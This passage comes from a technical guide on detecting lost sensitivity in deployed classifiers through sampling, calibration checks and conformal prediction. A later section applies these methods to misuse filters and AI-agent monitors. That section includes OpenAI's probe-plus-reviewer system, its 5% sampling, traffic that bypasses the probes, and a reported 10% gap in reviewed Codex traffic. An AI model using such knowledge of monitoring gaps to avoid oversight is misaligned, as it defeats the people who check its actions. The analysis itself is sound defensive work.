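After the fall to 2,380 alerts a day, precision is 16.8% if sensitivity halved and 16.4% if prevalence halved. A test that distinguishes these two values four times in five needs about 58,000 labelled alerts, which means labelling every alert for more than three weeks. Ordinary changes in prevalence over those weeks would probably shift precision by more than 0.4 percentage points.

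Below the threshold, the two explanations differ by a factor of six.

| Situation | Cases below the threshold | Missed cases | Share missed | Expected in 2,000 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97,220 | 200 | 0.21% | 4 |
| Sensitivity halved | 97,620 | 600 | 0.61% | 12 |
| Fewer positives | 97,620 | 97 | 0.10% | 2 |

The operator can conclude that sensitivity has fallen if the 2,000 labels include six or more positives, and that prevalence has fallen otherwise. This rule gives the wrong answer about 1.7% of the time under either explanation. It works even when the lost positives now score in the low band, where the mixture test can't detect them. However, 2,000 labels are too few to reliably distinguish two expected positives from four, so they don't show whether missed cases have halved or stayed at their old level.

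Small samples often contain no missed cases. With 300 labels, the operator would find none 16% of the time even if sensitivity had halved, and would then estimate a sensitivity of 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes this problem in legal document searches, where sensitivity is called recall. He points out that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to keep the sample small, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a document they missed.

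Finding no positives among *n* randomly sampled cases rules out only rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 labels, that limit is 1%, or 976 missed cases a day. With 400 confirmed alerts a day, sensitivity could still be as low as 29%.

### Sampling by score band

Instead of sampling all the cases below the threshold together, the operator can take a chosen number at random from each score band. Each label then represents a known number of cases:

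estimated positives in a band = cases in the band × positives found / cases labelled

estimated sensitivity = estimated true alerts / (estimated true alerts + estimated missed cases).

Suppose 400 positives have fallen into the low band, which now holds 89,600 cases, while the middle band still holds 8,020. Reviewers label 1,000 cases from each band and find 6 positives in the low band and 12 in the middle. Each low-band label represents 89.6 cases and each middle-band label 8.02, so the estimate is 538 + 96 = 634 missed cases. Investigators have confirmed 400 alerts, so estimated sensitivity is 400 / 1,034, or 39%, close to the true 40%. Pooling the 18 positives in 2,000 labels without these weights would give an estimate of 879 missed cases and a sensitivity of 31%.

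The estimate needs an interval because it rests mostly on six positives. Webber recommends simulating many plausible numbers of positives for each band, given what the sample found. The operator calculates sensitivity for each simulation and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Here the interval is about 25% to 56%, which excludes the old sensitivity of 80%. Webber found that intervals based on a bell curve, which were common at the time, tended to contain the true value less often than they should.

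Estimates of sensitivity also tend to be too high when the sample contains few missed cases. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its sensitivity is 25%. Labelling 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rest gives an average estimate of 31%. In the invented example, the bias is only about two percentage points.

An operator who repeats the sampling every week also needs to account for repeated testing, for example with the confidence sequences described in the previous section.

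### Choosing where to sample

Sampling only just below the threshold, where positives are more common, can overestimate sensitivity because it leaves out positives with much lower scores. If the invented classifier's operator sampled only the middle band after 400 positives had moved to the low band, reviewers would find evidence of about 100 missed cases. With 400 detected cases out of an apparent 500, estimated sensitivity would be 80%, when the true figure is 40%.

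Labelling a few cases from the low band does not solve the problem. The table shows the typical error in the estimated number of missed cases for three ways of allocating 2,000 labels, when the true number is 600.

| Labels below the threshold | If 400 positives slip to the middle band | If 400 positives sink to the low band |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random from both bands together | 170 | 170 |
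| 1,000 from each band | 110 | 210 |
| 1,950 from the middle band, 50 from the low band | 420 | 940 |

When 400 positives have dropped into the low band and only 50 labels come from it, reviewers find none of them about three times in four, and estimated sensitivity is again about 80%. If they find one, it counts as 1,792 positives, and estimated sensitivity falls to about 17%. The estimated number of missed cases is right on average, but any single estimate is almost useless. An operator who doesn't know where the positives went should take at least half the labels from the low band.

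Banded sampling can still need far fewer labels than random sampling if positives remain in the score bands where they are expected. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested it on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of a central bank's talks with firms. The researchers took 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. The reported spread of the sensitivity estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

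In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) give each group of cases its proportional share of the labels. Within each group, they favour cases the classifier is likely to get wrong, such as those where it is least certain. A case three times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling then counts one-third as much in the estimate. The estimated error rate is right on average as long as every case has some chance of selection.

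On handwritten digits (MNIST) with 100 labels, this method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, which would have needed about 900 labels for the same precision. The gains were smaller on breast cancer data (1.65 times with 50 labels) and credit defaults (1.42 times with 500). On another set of digits, favouring likely errors without dividing the cases into groups worked better (3.4 times, against 2.2).

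These experiments estimated the overall error rate on ordinary test sets, where classifiers tend to make mistakes on uncertain cases. Evasion causes confident mistakes instead. A method that favours uncertain cases would therefore rarely pick the invented classifier's 400 positives whose scores have dropped, and each one it did pick would have a very large weight in the estimate.

Scores can also help after labelling. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a method that takes the average score of all cases in a band and adds the average of label minus score in the labelled sample. This reduces the estimate's error if scores correlate with labels within the band. It would hardly help in the low band, where positives whose scores have fallen score the same as negatives.

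### Reviewer error

When positives are rare, even careful reviewers can mislabel more negatives as positive than there are real positives. Suppose prevalence has halved, so a random sample of 2,000 cases from below the threshold contains two positives. If reviewers mislabel 0.5% of the negatives, they add ten false ones. The operator then sees twelve positives, the number expected if sensitivity had halved.

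Overlooked positives matter less. If reviewers miss one positive in ten, the expected count after sensitivity halves drops from about 12 to 11.

The remedy that takes the least work is for a second reviewer to check every case that the first calls positive, which in this example means twelve extra reviews. If the reviewers erred independently, almost no false positives would remain, but both may misjudge a confusing case. Reviewers also shouldn't see the classifier's scores, because a low score might lead them to call a case negative. Mixing in a few known positives helps to measure how many they miss.

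### Comparing predicted and observed frequencies

The same labels show whether the scores are still calibrated. The operator compares the predicted share of positives in each score band with the weighted share that reviewers found. A graph of these pairs, called a calibration curve, follows the diagonal if the scores are calibrated.

Converting probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), helps because a prevalence shift changes the log-odds in every band by the same amount. The table gives the true frequencies for the invented classifier, with changes in log-odds in brackets.

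| Band | Predicted | Observed if positives became rarer | Observed if 400 positives sank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.11% | 0.05% (−0.72) | 0.56% (+1.61) |
| Middle | 1.25% | 0.61% (−0.72) | 1.25% (0) |
| High | 28.8% | 16.4% (−0.72) | 16.8% (−0.69) |

Two numbers summarise the pattern. The calibration intercept is the single offset *a* that best fits

log-odds of a positive = a + log-odds of the score.

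It is 0 if the scores are right on average and negative if they are too high. The calibration slope is the multiplier *b* in

log-odds of a positive = a + b × log-odds of the score.

A slope of 1 means the scores are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, so high scores are too high and low scores are too low.

If positives became rarer, the invented classifier's calibration intercept would be −0.72 and its calibration slope would stay at 1. If 400 positives dropped from the high score band to the low one, the slope would fall to about 0.61, but the intercept would be only +0.16. Scores in the high band would be too high and those in the low band too low, and these errors would mostly cancel out, so an operator who checked only the intercept would see little wrong.

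AUROC measures ranking (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), which neither number does. Fewer positives would leave the invented classifier's AUROC at 0.93, while the positives whose scores sank would lower it to about 0.72. The slope can change without the ranking getting much worse. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a thyroid cancer model with a slope of only 0.30 on patients from elsewhere, but an AUROC of nearly 0.90.

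Scores that no longer rank cases correctly are much harder to repair than scores that are all too high or too low. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026) tested a model on 362,664 crypto tokens, of which 803 were positive. The model's average prediction was about one-fifteenth of the actual positive rate. Raising all the scores would correct the average, but the model would still not separate positive tokens from negative ones, because its AUROC was 0.46 (chance is 0.5) and its calibration slope was 0.013.

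The accuracy of these checks depends much more on the number of positives than on the total number of labels. When positives are rare, the margin of error for the intercept is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of positives, or about 0.4 for 25 positives and 0.2 for 100. Checks on individual bands are less accurate still. In normal operation, 1,000 labels from the invented classifier's low band contain an average of 1.1 positives, and about a third of such samples contain none. Finding no positives is therefore weak evidence about whether the predicted 0.11% is right.

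The slope is especially uncertain because estimating it requires comparing positives with very different scores. If an operator has hundreds of confirmed alerts but only six labelled positives from the low band, the slope depends heavily on those six.

The calibration slope also needs to be compared with the slope in the reference period. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports slopes of about 0.64 for random forest models applied to later loans. The same models already had slopes of about 0.58 on data from the original setting, so the later slopes alone would have wrongly suggested decay.

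### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

A simple formula corrects the scores after a pure prevalence shift. Let π be the old prevalence and π′ the new one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case with score *s* is positive were

P(positive | s) / P(negative | s) = [P(s | positive) / P(s | negative)] × [π / (1 − π)].

In a prevalence shift, each class keeps its old score distribution, so the first factor on the right stays the same. Only the second changes, which gives

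new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into the addition of a constant, so a prevalence shift produces a uniform offset. This correction is equivalent to the adjustment that Saerens and colleagues repeat in their iterative method.

For the invented classifier, prevalence falls from 1% to 0.487%. This multiplies the odds by (0.00487 / 0.99513) / (0.01 / 0.99) = 0.484, whose natural logarithm is about −0.72. A score of 0.288 has odds of 0.404. Multiplying by 0.484 gives odds of 0.196, which convert back to 0.196 / 1.196, or 16.4%, the true share of positives in the high band after the change. A score of 0.50 would become 0.33.

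The correction keeps cases in the same order, so it can't recover positives that now score like negatives.

The formula also assumes that the old scores were calibrated. For the iterative method, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the average score on labelled reference cases is a better starting point than the true share of positives.

A real change in prevalence can require a large offset. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* studied a heart complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. The complication occurred in 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in another, a difference that alone corresponds to an offset of about 1.5. The researchers corrected the model by re-estimating only its intercept.

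### Studies of calibration decay

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment in a large healthcare organisation. The systems predicted deterioration on hospital wards (A), sepsis (B), a diagnosis in outpatient clinics (C) and poor outcomes after a scan (D). Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study. The table compares validation before deployment, the first six months of use and the period after that.

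| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsened earlier and more consistently than ranking. This is clearest for systems A and B, whose AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months. System D supports the conclusion less strongly, since its AUROC fell by 0.03 over the same period.

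The slopes fell along with the intercepts, so a change in prevalence alone doesn't explain the decay. Slopes tended to be lower when more inputs were missing, but had little association with changes in patient demographics. These are correlations from four systems in one organisation. Systems A and B prompted staff to act, so successful treatment may have made some correct warnings look like false alarms.

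Other recent studies found mainly an offset. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, fitted a research model, which was not deployed, to a 2015 survey of US students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 and its calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.01, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys, most of all in 2017, when the calibration intercept was −0.27.

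*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* found a similar pattern in a model of severe tooth loss built on 2016 survey data. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but there were 21% fewer positives than the model predicted.

A uniform offset does not prove that only prevalence has changed. In three of Ma and colleagues' surveys, changes in the students' answers raised the predicted risk, while changes in the link between answers and suicide attempts lowered the actual risk. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death in Polish intensive care units differed between periods. The calibration slope still stayed near 1, partly because those changes counteracted each other.

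Calibration doesn't always decay. A suicide risk model kept both its ranking accuracy and its calibration across about 13.1 million later healthcare visits, according to a study by Simon and others cited by Ma and colleagues.

Correcting a model's calibration doesn't necessarily restore its accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia from 2014 to 2023, and updated them whenever monitoring showed they needed it. The updates stabilised the calibration of the death and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. The readmission model was updated six times and recovered both.

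There is less evidence from outside medicine. In the credit study, recalibrating on later loans reduced the average calibration error by 64% to 93%. The recalibration used labels that a lender would not yet have had, so the reduction shows how much of the error was correctable in principle. Recalibrating with a single offset would not change the models' AUROC, which was only 0.62 to 0.66.

Ma and colleagues also measured how many labels are needed to correct a score. They counted a score as well calibrated if its intercept was within 0.10 of zero and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. Re-estimating only the intercept produced a well-calibrated score in 76% to 88% of trials with 1,000 labels, which typically included 79 to 114 suicide attempts, and in 92% to 100% of trials with 2,000 labels. Re-estimating both the intercept and the slope with 1,000 labels succeeded less often, in 66% to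 84% of trials, because the extra parameter added more random error.

About 9% of the students had attempted suicide, so positives were much more common than in the invented example. At a prevalence of 1%, an operator would need to label about 10,000 random cases to find 100 positives, and at 0.49%, more than 20,000. The 2,000 labels that are enough to detect lost sensitivity are therefore too few for precise recalibration.

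### Audited conformal prediction

Small labelled samples can also help identify the cases on which a classifier is unreliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not require the operator to know what kind of shift has occurred. The method gives each new case a set of possible categories, without changing the classifier. For a two-way classifier, the set might be "positive", "negative" or both.

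The method splits a random sample of recently labelled cases into two parts and uses one to train an audit model, which predicts whether the classifier is right about a case. If the classifier outputs "positive" and the audit model gives a 70% chance that this is right, the method assigns the case a 70% probability of being positive and a 30% probability of being negative.

The other part sets the cut-off. For each labelled case in it, the method measures how implausible the true category is under these probabilities, then chooses a cut-off that at least 90% of the cases fall within. The set for a new case contains every category within the cut-off. If new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, this guarantees that at least 90% of sets contain the true category on average, even if the audit model is poor.

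Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue slides, 90% from the hospital where the classifier was trained and 10% from another. All the methods they compared reached about 90% coverage overall, so the important difference was on the hardest slides, where the original classifier was right only about 17% of the time. The table shows how often the sets for those slides contained the true category, and how many categories each set contained on average across all slides.

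| Method | Hardest slides, 200 labels | Hardest slides, 2,000 labels | Set size, 200 labels | Set size, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 18% | 24% | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Original classifier, scores rescaled | 25% | 29% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Retrained classifier | 86% | 91% | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| With an audit model | 64% | 90% | 1.07 | 1.03 |

Rescaling the scores barely helped. The audit model raised coverage of the hardest slides considerably while keeping the prediction sets small. Retraining covered those slides better with 200 labels, but it assigned both categories to many more slides, and a doctor can't use that result to determine whether a tumour is present.

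The 90% guarantee is much less useful when positives are rare, because sets containing only "negative" would meet it without covering any positives. The audit model would also have few missed cases to learn from. After sensitivity halves, 2,000 labels drawn at random from all cases contain about 52 errors, 40 of them false alarms. If the operator used half the labels for training, they would include only about six missed positives. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train when labels are very scarce.

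## Filters that screen the traffic of language models

Developers of language models run classifiers on their models' traffic to catch people who use a model for harm, such as planning a cyberattack. Each case is an exchange, usually a user's prompt and the model's answer. Some of these filters read the text. They include guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and prompted classifiers, which are general-purpose models instructed to do the same.

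Other filters, called activation probes, use the screened model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the basic version as a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) on the activations of one layer of the model. Probes take very little compute, so they often run first, and a classifier that needs more compute checks what they flag. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use this arrangement. If each of two stages catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, together they catch about 90%.

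Lost sensitivity is even harder to notice in these filters than in fraud detection. Harmful exchanges are very rare, and some users who attempt them change tactics when a filter stops them. A cardholder may dispute a fraudulent payment, but someone who got harmful help from a model has no reason to report it. People do complain when a filter blocks a legitimate request, so false alarms come to light sooner than missed cases, as they did with the hospital alerts in Boston. Developers also keep replacing the screened model, which can change the alert rate even if neither the users nor the filter has changed.

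### Ten thousand alerts, ninety of them true

Suppose a filter screens 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%. The table shows how different changes would affect the daily alert count, measured in Poisson standard deviations (about 100 alerts).

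| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Change in standard deviations | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 | | 10 |
| Sensitivity halved | 45 | 10,000 | 10,045 | −0.4 | 55 |
| All detection lost | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | −0.9 | 100 |
| Harmful use doubled | 180 | 10,000 | 10,180 | +0.9 | 20 |
| False positive rate 0.12% | 90 | 12,000 | 12,090 | +20 | 10 |
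| Filter stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |

If the filter stopped detecting harmful exchanges altogether, the number of alerts would fall by less than it often does by chance. An increase in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.1009% would hide that fall. The alert rate almost directly measures the false positive rate, so it quickly reveals a broken filter or a surge of false alarms, but not a loss of sensitivity.

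A CUSUM would help only if the count were unusually steady. With only Poisson variation, it would take about 12 days on average to signal a total loss of detection. If the underlying rate also varied by 10% from day to day, it would take about 450 days, with a false alarm every 940 days.

Checking alerts is more informative. A random 500 of each day's alerts contain between four and five true ones on average, so two days without any would be very unlikely by chance. But this could also happen if the harmful users had left. Labelling random exchanges that raised no alert could show whether the filter is missing harmful ones, but the 2,000 labels that were enough for the earlier classifier would contain only 0.02 harmful exchanges on average, even if the filter caught nothing. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 labels with no positives.

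### Agreement with a stronger classifier

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a filter in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

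At a rate of 1%, the hypothetical filter would raise about 100,000 false alerts a day. Reviewers could not check them all, so they would need something like the priority score to decide which to check first.

The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, which can differ from sensitivity. Suppose the stronger classifier correctly flags 80 of 100 harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 78% of those, or about 62. The true sensitivity of self-assessment could then be from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 20 it catches. It would be near 62% if both classifiers tend to miss the same conversations.

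Some evidence suggests that language models share mistakes. Tech Trenches, a software blog, cites a study of more than 350 models. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The blog also cites a panel of nine models that was worth only about two independent votes. These studies did not test misuse filters, but a developer who uses one model to check another should expect the same problem.

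Shared mistakes also bias a common way to estimate missed cases from two filters. If filters A and B make independent errors, then

total harmful exchanges ≈ (confirmed by A × confirmed by B) / confirmed by both.

Suppose filter A catches 90 of 100 harmful exchanges and filter B catches 80. If their errors are independent, they catch 72 in common, and the formula correctly gives a total of 100. If they catch 78 in common, the formula gives about 92, and A's estimated sensitivity rises to about 98%, although its true sensitivity is still 90%. The method therefore works best with filters that differ as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so what it misses evidently differs at least in part from what they miss.

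### Overconfident guard models

A guard model's scores are often a poor guide to how likely an exchange is to be harmful. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open-source guards on 12 public benchmarks. They got a probability from each guard by rescaling the raw values it assigned to its possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", so that they added up to 1.

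They then grouped the predictions by confidence and measured the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. The weighted average of these gaps is the expected calibration error, which is 0% for perfect calibration. On prompts, this error averaged 14.4% for the best guard, WildGuard, and 28.5% for the worst, Llama-Guard. On answers, the averages ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence, which their accuracy did not justify.

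On prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard classified well but was poorly calibrated, with an F1 score of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%.

Such scores are hard to use for monitoring. If nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, the mixture test has few cases in the middle band. Adding up expected errors is even less reliable when positives are this rare. If the invented filter's scores were too high by an average of 0.01 percentage points, the sum over 10 million exchanges would overstate the number of harmful ones by 1,000.

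Perfect calibration on a benchmark wouldn't solve this problem, because harmful prompts are much more common in benchmarks than in ordinary traffic. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are harmful and a guard correctly gives one prompt a 99% chance of being harmful. If harmful prompts look the same in live traffic but make up only 1 in 100,000, correcting for prevalence lowers that score to about 0.1%.

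Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw values by a constant to make the scores less extreme, worked better for answers. Contextual calibration, which estimates a guard's overall bias towards one label and removes it, worked better for prompts and needs no labelled examples. The guards they tested are at least two years old, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

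### When the screened model is replaced

The effect of a new version of the screened model on a filter depends on what the filter reads. A filter on prompts is affected only if people start asking for different things. A filter on answers may raise more false alarms if the new model writes longer or more technical answers. An activation probe is fitted to one model's internal activations, so developers usually have to train a new probe for a new model. With self-assessment, the screened model is also the filter, so a new model replaces both.

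To measure this effect in answer filters, Liu and colleagues ran the same guards on answers from ten models. The table shows the range of results for four of the guards.

| Guard | F1 score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 44% to 75% | 11% to 49% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 60% to 91% | 17% to 37% |
| MD-Judge | 56% to 93% | 14% to 26% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80% to 100% | 3% to 30% |

All four guards had their lowest F1 score on answers from Llama 2. This may be because Llama 2 refused more often, which would have made fewer of its answers harmful. F1 falls when positives become rarer, even if a guard's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. For example, a guard with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has an F1 score of 90% if half the answers are harmful, but 64% if a tenth are.

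The same ambiguity arises after a model release. Fewer alerts on answers may mean that the new model refuses more harmful requests, or that the filter no longer recognises its harmful answers. Recording refusals separately, as self-assessment does, helps distinguish these cases. Each combination of model and filter also needs its own reference period.

During a gradual release, the developer can compare the two models on live traffic. If a random million exchanges go to each model, the invented filter should raise about 1,009 alerts for each. A 10% rise for the new model would be about 2.2 standard errors. But only 9 of each 1,009 alerts are true, so even a complete loss of detection would lower the count by only 9 and go unnoticed. To check for such a loss, the developer needs known-answer inputs that include harmful prompts and fresh answers from the new model.

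Changing the model behind a filter can also change how much the filter catches. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI attributes part of this advantage to a monitoring prompt it had optimised for Sol, so a developer who swaps the model but keeps the prompt may lose some detection.

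### A hosted model that changed quietly

A model can also change without a new release. Anthropic's postmortem on Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025 describes three bugs. One began sending some messages to the wrong type of server on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and a third could discard the most probable next word. The postmortem did not concern classifiers, but the same kinds of fault could affect a filter that screens a hosted model or runs on one.

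Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to a routine change in how the company distributed traffic among its servers. A team filtering the model's answers could have seen its alert rate change with no new model version in its log.

Breaking the rate down by platform might have helped, since misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests to the affected model on Amazon's cloud service, compared with 16% overall. A team would also have been much more likely to find the fault by sending 100 test inputs in separate sessions than in one session, because after one request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too.

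A control model can help show whether the test itself has changed. Tech Trenches describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions every day and runs a control model alongside it. The tracker fixes the model's effort setting, so it wouldn't detect a change to the default.

### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers that mainly watches OpenAI's own AI agents for unauthorised behaviour, rather than users for misuse, but has the same problem of finding missed cases. According to NDTV Profit, activation probes screen the activity first, and an AI reviewer then checks everything they flag and a random 5% of what they pass. Diario TI reports that OpenAI samples the passed activity because it is still assessing whether the probes catch unknown forms of misbehaviour.

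A random sample like this can estimate how much the first screen misses. If the invented filter's developer did the same, it would send about 500,000 unflagged exchanges a day for further review. Those exchanges would include an average of 3.5 harmful ones a week at 90% sensitivity, about 19 if sensitivity halved and 35 if the filter caught nothing. If harmful use halved instead, the number would fall to about 1.8, so the sample can distinguish lost sensitivity from fewer attempts.

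Each harmful exchange in the sample represents 20 in the traffic. If reviewers found four in a week, they would estimate 80 missed cases. With 630 confirmed alerts, estimated sensitivity would be 89%, with a 95% interval of about 75% to 97%. This estimate is precise enough to detect a collapse in sensitivity within a week, but not a drop of a few points.

These numbers hold only if the reviewer makes no mistakes. A reviewer with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 500 harmless exchanges a day in the sample, compared with one harmful exchange every two days, so each flag would need a further check. In OpenAI's system, an investigative agent examines what the reviewer flags. The estimate also leaves out anything that both the probes and the reviewer miss.

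The sample is better at finding heavy users. If the filter missed 20 of someone's harmful exchanges, a random 5% sample of all exchanges has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If it missed 100, the chance is 99%. These figures hold if the developer samples exchanges independently and a reviewer can recognise the harm from a single exchange.

The 5% sample covers only activity that goes through the probes. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its staff's use of Codex, a programming assistant, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. False alarms limit how OpenAI can respond. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night. Most other alerts reach staff only during working hours, and alerts from internal Codex use do not page anyone. OpenAI's post includes no detection rates.

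Sampling screened traffic cannot reveal activity that never reaches the filter. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. If the invented filter suddenly lost a tenth of its traffic, its alerts would fall by about 1,009 a day, or ten Poisson standard deviations. A gap present from the start would also affect the reference period, so the developer would have to find it by comparing the number of exchanges the model handled with the number the filter scored.

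## Deciding whether to change the threshold, the model or nothing

The right response to a change in alerts depends on its likely cause. A response that doesn't fit the cause can hide the problem or build it into the classifier.

| Cause | Response | Likely mistake | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model, threshold or settings | Roll back the change | Retrain | The classifier keeps missing cases for weeks while the team collects labels |
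| Fault in the data feed | Repair the feed | Retrain on the faulty data | The new model learns from false values and fails once someone repairs the feed |
| Prevalence shift | Correct the scores for the new prevalence | Lower the threshold to restore the old count | In the invented example, 400 more investigations a day find two or three positives |
| Scores too high or too low, but ranking intact | Recalibrate | Retrain | The team pays for a new model that may rank cases no better |
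| Positives or negatives look different, and ranking is worse | Retrain on new labels | Recalibrate | Cases stay in the same order, so missed positives still rank below harmless cases |
| Harmless shift | Record it and change nothing | Retrain | The team takes on the cost and risk of a release for no benefit |

A rollback is quick and easy to reverse, so it is often worth trying when a release is only the probable cause. Retraining is slow and needs labels, so it calls for stronger evidence.

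### What an alert is worth

Suppose the operator of the invented classifier spends $5 on each investigation and saves $50 for each positive caught. An alert is then worth investigating if the case is at least 10% likely to be positive.

The alert threshold stays at 10% when positives become rarer, but fewer cases reach it. Correcting for a prevalence of 0.49% lowers an old score of 0.15 to about 0.08, so that case should no longer raise an alert. The alert count should fall further, and an operator who tries to restore it is working against the correction.

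The same figures can be used to decide when to pause alerts. After sensitivity halves, investigating 2,380 alerts a day costs $11,900 and saves $20,000, so pausing them would lose $8,100 a day and raise missed cases from 600 to 1,000. Pausing would make sense only if precision fell below 10%, for example because the 400 true alerts came with more than 3,600 false ones. In hospitals, alerts also take up staff attention, which is why the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts.

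### Lowering the threshold until the count looks normal

Lowering the threshold just to restore the alert count is a mistake, because the extra alerts may include few of the missed positives. Suppose 400 positives a day have dropped into the low band, sensitivity has fallen to 40%, and the operator lowers the threshold until alerts return to 2,780. If the 400 extra alerts come evenly from the middle band, where 1.25% of cases are positive, they contain about 5 true positives.

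| | After the fall | Threshold lowered to restore the count | Threshold lowered to restore sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,380 | 2,780 | 64,160 |
| True alerts | 400 | 405 | 800 |
| Missed cases | 600 | 595 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 40.5% | 80% |
| Precision | 16.8% | 14.6% | 1.2% |

The extra investigations cost $2,000 a day and save $250. Cases just below the old threshold may have a somewhat higher share of positives than the rest of the band, but even if all 400 lost positives had moved to the middle band, the extra alerts would contain only about 24. The larger problem is that the alert count looks normal again, so the control chart stops signaling and nobody looks for the 595 positives that the classifier still misses each day.

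If positives are spread evenly through the low band, as in the last column, restoring sensitivity would require investigating nearly two-thirds of all cases, because no threshold can separate positives from negatives with the same score.

Moving the threshold works if a release has lowered every score without changing the order of the cases, because the right new threshold then selects the same cases as before. Known-answer inputs can confirm that the release had this effect, but rolling it back is usually simpler.

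### Resetting the reference after every alarm

A related mistake is to make the latest data the new reference whenever an alarm goes off. If 2,380 alerts a day becomes the reference, the alarm stops while the classifier keeps missing 600 positives. If someone later fixes the fault, the return to 2,780 alerts sets off an alarm, and the operator may look for a problem with the repair.

A test on robots shows how much this can reduce detection. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when it predicts that a robot will fail a task. When the monitor adjusted its alarm threshold using only successful attempts, it flagged 94% of failures, with false alarms on 8% of successes. When it used every attempt, including failures, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failures. An operator who checked only the false alarm rate would have preferred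 the second version.

The operator should reset the reference only after finding the cause and confirming with a labelled sample that the classifier's current accuracy is acceptable.

### A mortality model in seven Toronto hospitals

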